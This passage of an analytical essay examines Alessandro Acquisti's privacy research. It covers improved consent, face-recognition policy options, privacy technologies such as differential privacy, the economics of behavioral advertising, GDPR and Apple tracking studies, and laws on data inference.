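The most constructive reply is that consent can be improved. In an experiment that Acquisti and colleagues describe, participants used their own credit cards to buy batteries or a sex toy through a special search engine. When the search engine showed only prices, most bought from the cheapest seller. When it also clearly rated each seller's privacy protection, most paid about 5% more to buy from a more protective one. The 15-second experiment also suggests a remedy, since the notice worked when the questions followed immediately. A firm could ask for permission at the moment it matters, and ask again when the use changes. Acquisti and his colleagues consider continuing consent a possible solution, but note that there is a limit to how often a system can request it.

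Cofone (2026) proposes another way to improve consent. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, he argues that the supposed paradox comes from uncertainty about risks rather than from inconsistency, so people should be able to revisit old disclosures as new risks become apparent. This addresses the inference problem better than a longer notice because nobody has to predict every future use, but it would still come too late for a job applicant whom an employer has already rejected.

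Acquisti has not ruled out consent either. The options he presented to the Senate in 2012 included requiring explicit consent for matching faces in public. People would then decide about the identification itself, which is much easier to understand than everything that might follow from posting a photo. The rule would be awkward to apply in a street, though, because a camera generally has to scan a passer-by's face before the software can tell whether she has agreed.

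## What protections does he call for, and would they work?

In 2012 Acquisti gave the Senate five options for limiting face recognition and endorsed none of them. Acquisti called them worth investigating, and said they had trade-offs that "we are only beginning to appreciate". They were:

- privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow some use of data while limiting what it reveals, such as software that alters faces in stored images so that they no longer match;
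- moratoriums on particular uses, which the campaign group EPIC had called for earlier that year;
- a duty to get people's explicit consent before tracking or matching their faces in public;
- "do-not-recognize-me" mechanisms for people who object;
- laws that put obligations on anyone who uses face recognition to identify people and collect their data.

The last option fits his argument best because it does not require people to notice what is happening. A do-not-recognize-me list is harder to build than it sounds, since the software would probably have to store a model of each objector's face to ignore it.

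He was firmer about industry self-regulation, which he thought unlikely to work. A large database of named faces gives a company power over many other services, so he expected companies to compete fiercely for one at the expense of privacy. He also thought they would gradually get consumers used to face recognition. Face.com, whose software suggested tags on Facebook, promised not to recognise anyone who hid their tags. Acquisti suspected that such cautious services were "bridgeheads" for more intrusive ones. His evidence was mostly Facebook's record of changing its defaults and reviving withdrawn features, which is a narrow basis for a claim about a whole industry.

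### Technologies that hide the data

Federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. To improve a phone keyboard, for example, each phone trains its own copy of the model on its owner's messages. The phone sends only the changes to the model back to a server, which averages them across many phones.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted test results to an outside server, which would add them up and return an encrypted total that only the hospital could decrypt. The method is much slower than doing the same work on unencrypted data.

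With either method, the result itself can still expose someone. If a clinic reports 40 patients with HIV on Monday and 41 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only one new patient registered in between has learned her status. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists defined in 2006, deals with this by adding random noise. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

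for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. In other words, changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from a single record.

Suppose a college asks 1,000 students whether they have ever cheated on an exam. Each student secretly flips a coin. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A cheater therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3 for both yes and no answers, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

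The college can still estimate how many students cheated. If the true share is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 400 students say yes, then p is about 30%. The noise roughly doubles the margin of error, from about 3 percentage points to 6. The protection is only partial, because someone who knew the 30% figure and saw one student's yes would raise their estimate of the chance that she had cheated from 30% to 56%.

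Now suppose the survey also finds that most students who skip lectures have cheated. A dean who knows that a student skips lectures can conclude that the student probably cheated, even if he never took the survey. Differential privacy allows this, because the finding would be almost the same with or without his record. It limits what others learn from a person's own record, but not what they can infer about him from patterns in the population. Target could have trained its pregnancy model with differential privacy and still used it on every shopper.

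### Who gains from behavioral advertising?

Acquisti's most developed case for regulation concerns behavioral advertising, in which firms choose ads for each person using records of their online activity. In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) argue that regulators "should feel empowered to pursue regulation on both ethical and economic grounds". They discuss limits on tracking, caps on the number of ads each person sees and antitrust action against large platforms, but don't settle on a particular rule. They also want regulators to encourage advertising firms to be open enough for independent researchers to study them.

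The industry argues that targeting benefits everyone because consumers get relevant ads and free services, merchants waste less money, and publishers earn more. Moradi and colleagues accept that this may be true of a single ad. But they think most of the gains may go to data intermediaries, the firms between these groups, such as ad exchanges and data brokers.

A firm that sells golf equipment might once have advertised in a golf magazine, where it competed mainly with other golf firms. Now an intermediary can find the same golfers anywhere online, so the firm bids against sellers of sports cars, Italian shoes and cooking classes. The price of reaching a golfer can rise, and the magazine loses power over advertisers, who can reach its readers elsewhere. Merchants may also have to buy targeted ads just to keep up. If two golf shops share a town's customers equally, either could gain by being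 the only one to advertise, but if both advertise, they share the customers as before and both pay the platform.

Google, Meta and Amazon take more than 65% of digital advertising revenue. Meta and Google's parent company have operating margins of about 25%, compared with an advertising industry average of about 11%. In one field experiment, an ad platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from an ad but charged the merchant about 8.12%. Intermediaries therefore seem to do very well, but it doesn't follow that everyone else would be better off without targeting. Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little research on how the different groups share the gains.

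Acquisti has put the point more strongly in public. LaMontagne's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising* quotes a piece published by the radio station WBUR in which Acquisti finds "little robust empirical evidence" that anyone except the intermediaries benefits. Yet Acquisti's own article cites studies in which targeting increased clicks, raised publishers' revenue per ad and saved consumers some searching.

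### The FTC workshop

Acquisti spoke on the first panel of the FTC's *Workshop on Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* on 26 February 2026. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC’s “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop* (2026), he said that policymakers' main challenge is to weigh largely intangible privacy harms against tangible, easily measured benefits. For example, there is no figure for the discomfort of being watched that is comparable to an advertiser's cost per new customer.

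Economists often try to fill this gap by asking people what they would pay for privacy or accept for giving it up. In *Quantifying Injuries & Benefits to Consumers*, Collis told the same panel about one such study, which he ran with Acquisti and others. The median social media user wanted $750 for their data, but 18% wanted less than $100 and a quarter wanted more than $10,000. When the researchers told participants about legal settlements over data breaches, 55% changed their answers. An average of such answers would be a poor measure of harm.

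Acquisti suggested that approaches based on externalities or consumer rights might capture these harms better (Perkins Coie, *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits*, 2026). He counted price discrimination and bad purchases as externalities, along with cases where one person's disclosure affects another's privacy (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar argued for a narrower definition, in which only harm to bystanders or to society counts, and a shopper who pays too much has just made a bad deal. His definition is closer to the usual meaning of "externality", since the shopper took part in the transaction. But inference also harms bystanders, for example when friends' disclosures reveal a man's sexual orientation.

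Ben-Shahar also warned that privacy laws can lead to deaths. California bars car insurers from setting premiums with devices that record how people drive. His slides cite studies in which such devices made drivers safer by up to 30% or more, and apply that figure to the state's 4,000 annual road deaths to estimate that 1,200 lives could be saved each year. This assumes that every driver would accept a device and improve as much as those who chose one, so the real number is probably much lower. Still, it is a fair challenge to researchers in the field, who have paid little attention to the downsides of privacy rules.

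The FTC's leadership seems unlikely to adopt Acquisti's approach. In *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Injuries & Benefits* (2026), Mufarrige, the agency's consumer-protection director, asked for empirical evidence of both injuries and benefits, and said that government is never better placed than consumers to make decisions about their lives. Acquisti calls the notice-and-consent system broken, but Mufarrige wanted to use it to support consumers' choices, according to Wiley Connect's *FTC Examines Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*.

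### Are targeted ads a good deal for consumers?

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, used two online experiments to test the claim that consumers benefit from targeted ads. The first had 489 participants, according to Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023). Participants browsed selected websites on their own computers, and the researchers recorded the ads they clicked on and searched Google for competing products. Each participant then compared products from these ads with products from the search and with random products from ads that other participants had received.

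The participants found the advertised products more relevant than the random ones. But the advertised products tended to cost more than those in the search results and to come from lower-quality vendors. At an MIT Sloan reunion in 2026, Acquisti said that "one out of five vendors in ads were F-rated", according to Shakin (2026), in *The Power of Data*.

This is good evidence that people should search before buying from an ad, but weaker evidence for restricting targeting. Even the random products came from ads shown to somebody else, so the experiment did not show what ads would look like if nobody could target them. Untargeted ads might also come from poor vendors. A higher price may be worth paying if the ad saves the shopper a search, and targeting may help small vendors that rank too low in search results for anyone to find them. Jiang, who discussed the study at an FTC conference, noted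 that it covered only people using Chrome on desktop computers, not mobile phones.

In a separate field experiment, Acquisti and two colleagues found that people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer of their purchases, while people who removed one became less satisfied with theirs. This supports the idea that advertising leads to bad purchases, but ad blockers remove other ads as well as targeted ones.

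The opposing evidence on consumers comes from Facebook, which has hidden ads from a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. Collis and his co-authors asked users with and without ads how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The answers averaged $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the ads do not seem to make Facebook much less valuable to its users. But users who don't know that an ad led them to a worse vendor would not include that loss in their answer.

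### After the GDPR and Apple's tracking limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts how firms collect and use personal data. In *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (2026), Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, including Acquisti, followed news and media websites in the EU and the United States over several years. EU sites at first reduced their tracking relative to US sites. The researchers found that the GDPR had no significant effect on how much new content EU sites produced or how much people engaged with it on social media, and they found no difference in how many sites survived.

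Acquisti concedes that the GDPR did some harm. He told the MIT reunion that anyone looking for evidence of it is "going to find it", but argued that much of the harm was short-term. Moradi and colleagues review several studies that found harm. In one, 1,084 online firms recorded 11.1% fewer page views and 13.3% less revenue after the GDPR, though part of each drop may reflect visits and sales that the firms could not record. In another, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, many of them old apps with few users.

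That second study also found that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%, and that the number of new apps that succeeded fell by a similar proportion. Moradi and colleagues answer the point about disappearing apps much better than the point about new ones. If developers never made an app that people would have liked, the loss may last even though nobody can see it.

The news study has a different weakness. Lefrere and colleagues conclude that EU sites kept going by changing what data they collected and how they asked for consent. Other researchers found that many sites used misleading consent pop-ups to keep tracking people. The GDPR may have done little lasting harm to news sites partly because it did little to restrict tracking. If so, a stricter law could do them more harm.

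Apple provided a cleaner test in 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The rule applied only to Apple devices, and Apple enforced it consistently. Cheyre, Acquisti and colleagues found that the number of apps in Apple's store fell at first and then rose above its earlier level. Other researchers found that complaints about fraud fell more in areas where more people had iPhones, which suggests that limits on tracking can protect people from fraud as well as annoying ads.

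Apple's rule also complicates Acquisti's view of self-regulation, because no law required Apple to impose it. But Apple had unusual incentives, and critics accused it of using privacy to weaken its advertising competitors. It also had the power to make other firms comply, which an industry association usually lacks.

### The costs to advertisers and publishers

The number of apps can recover even if merchants pay more to find customers. According to Perkins Coie, Nils Wernerfelt of Northwestern University said at the FTC workshop that limits such as Apple's had raised the median advertiser's cost of acquiring a customer by 37% and had hurt small businesses most.

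The figure appears to come from an experiment on Meta's platforms, not from a comparison of costs before and after Apple's change. Researchers delivered a small share of ads as if Meta had no data from other websites and apps, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*. The median cost of each additional customer was $43.88 with the data and 37% higher, or about $60, without it. A later version, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* by Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, put the increase at 31%. One of the four authors worked at Meta, which has an interest in the result, but random assignment makes this strong evidence that the data is useful to advertisers.

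It is less clear how far the result generalises. LaMontagne objects that Wernerfelt studied advertisers who were particularly dependent on Facebook, but may be confusing two studies. Moradi and colleagues make that criticism of work by Guy Aridor and others, who also found a figure of 37%, but for the fall in click-through rates among such advertisers. Wernerfelt's sample was much broader, although it covered only Meta. A better objection is that only a small share of ads lost the data, while competing ads kept it. If every advertiser lost it at once, they might all bid less for each ad, and the cost of a new customer could rise by less than 37%.

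The same problem affects research on publishers. Google found that its average payments to publishers fell by 52% when it switched off tracking cookies for a random group of users, but those publishers could have sold the same space through other exchanges. Another study, which Acquisti's article also cites, put the loss at as little as 4%. Laub, Miller and Skiera found in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* that the price of an ad fell by 24% without tracking, after allowing for differences between users, advertisers and publishers. They also found that most of the value came from identifying users, and that tracking their browsing history, which most people find intrusive, added little. So a rule against collecting browsing histories might protect people without costing publishers much.

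### Do limits on data also limit inference?

Limits on collection help most when an inference depends on linking data from different places. An advertiser that cannot follow a woman from a pregnancy forum to a shopping site has less evidence that she is pregnant. But Target used its own sales records, so a rule like Apple's would not have stopped it. Large platforms also learn a great deal about people from their activity on the platforms themselves. And once a firm has trained a model on data from people who agreed to share it, the firm may need only a few details to infer things about someone who refused.

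A government can sometimes remove the pattern that makes an inference possible, as the Social Security Administration did when it began assigning numbers randomly. It cannot remove the patterns in what people buy or whom they befriend, so the law has to regulate the inference or its use.

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes a firm's guesses about a customer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the extra protection for sensitive data also applies to facts deduced from other data, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. However, people's right to take their data to another company covers only data that they provided.

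American law varies by state, and LaMontagne counted 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws in early 2026. California's law lists inferences used to build a consumer profile as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that firms must disclose these inferences on request, even those they generated themselves. But the right to delete covers only information the firm collected from the consumer, so it arguably excludes the firm's inferences. Colorado's rules generally require consent for sensitive inferences. Washington's 2023 health-privacy law expressly covers health information that firms use machine learning to infer from other data, so it would probably apply to a pregnancy prediction like Target's.

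These laws therefore address inference more directly than limits on tracking do, but many of the rights are useless to consumers who never learn of the inference. Direct restrictions on what firms may infer, or on how they may use the inferences, would not depend on consumers knowing about them, though a regulator would still need access to firms' systems to enforce the restrictions.
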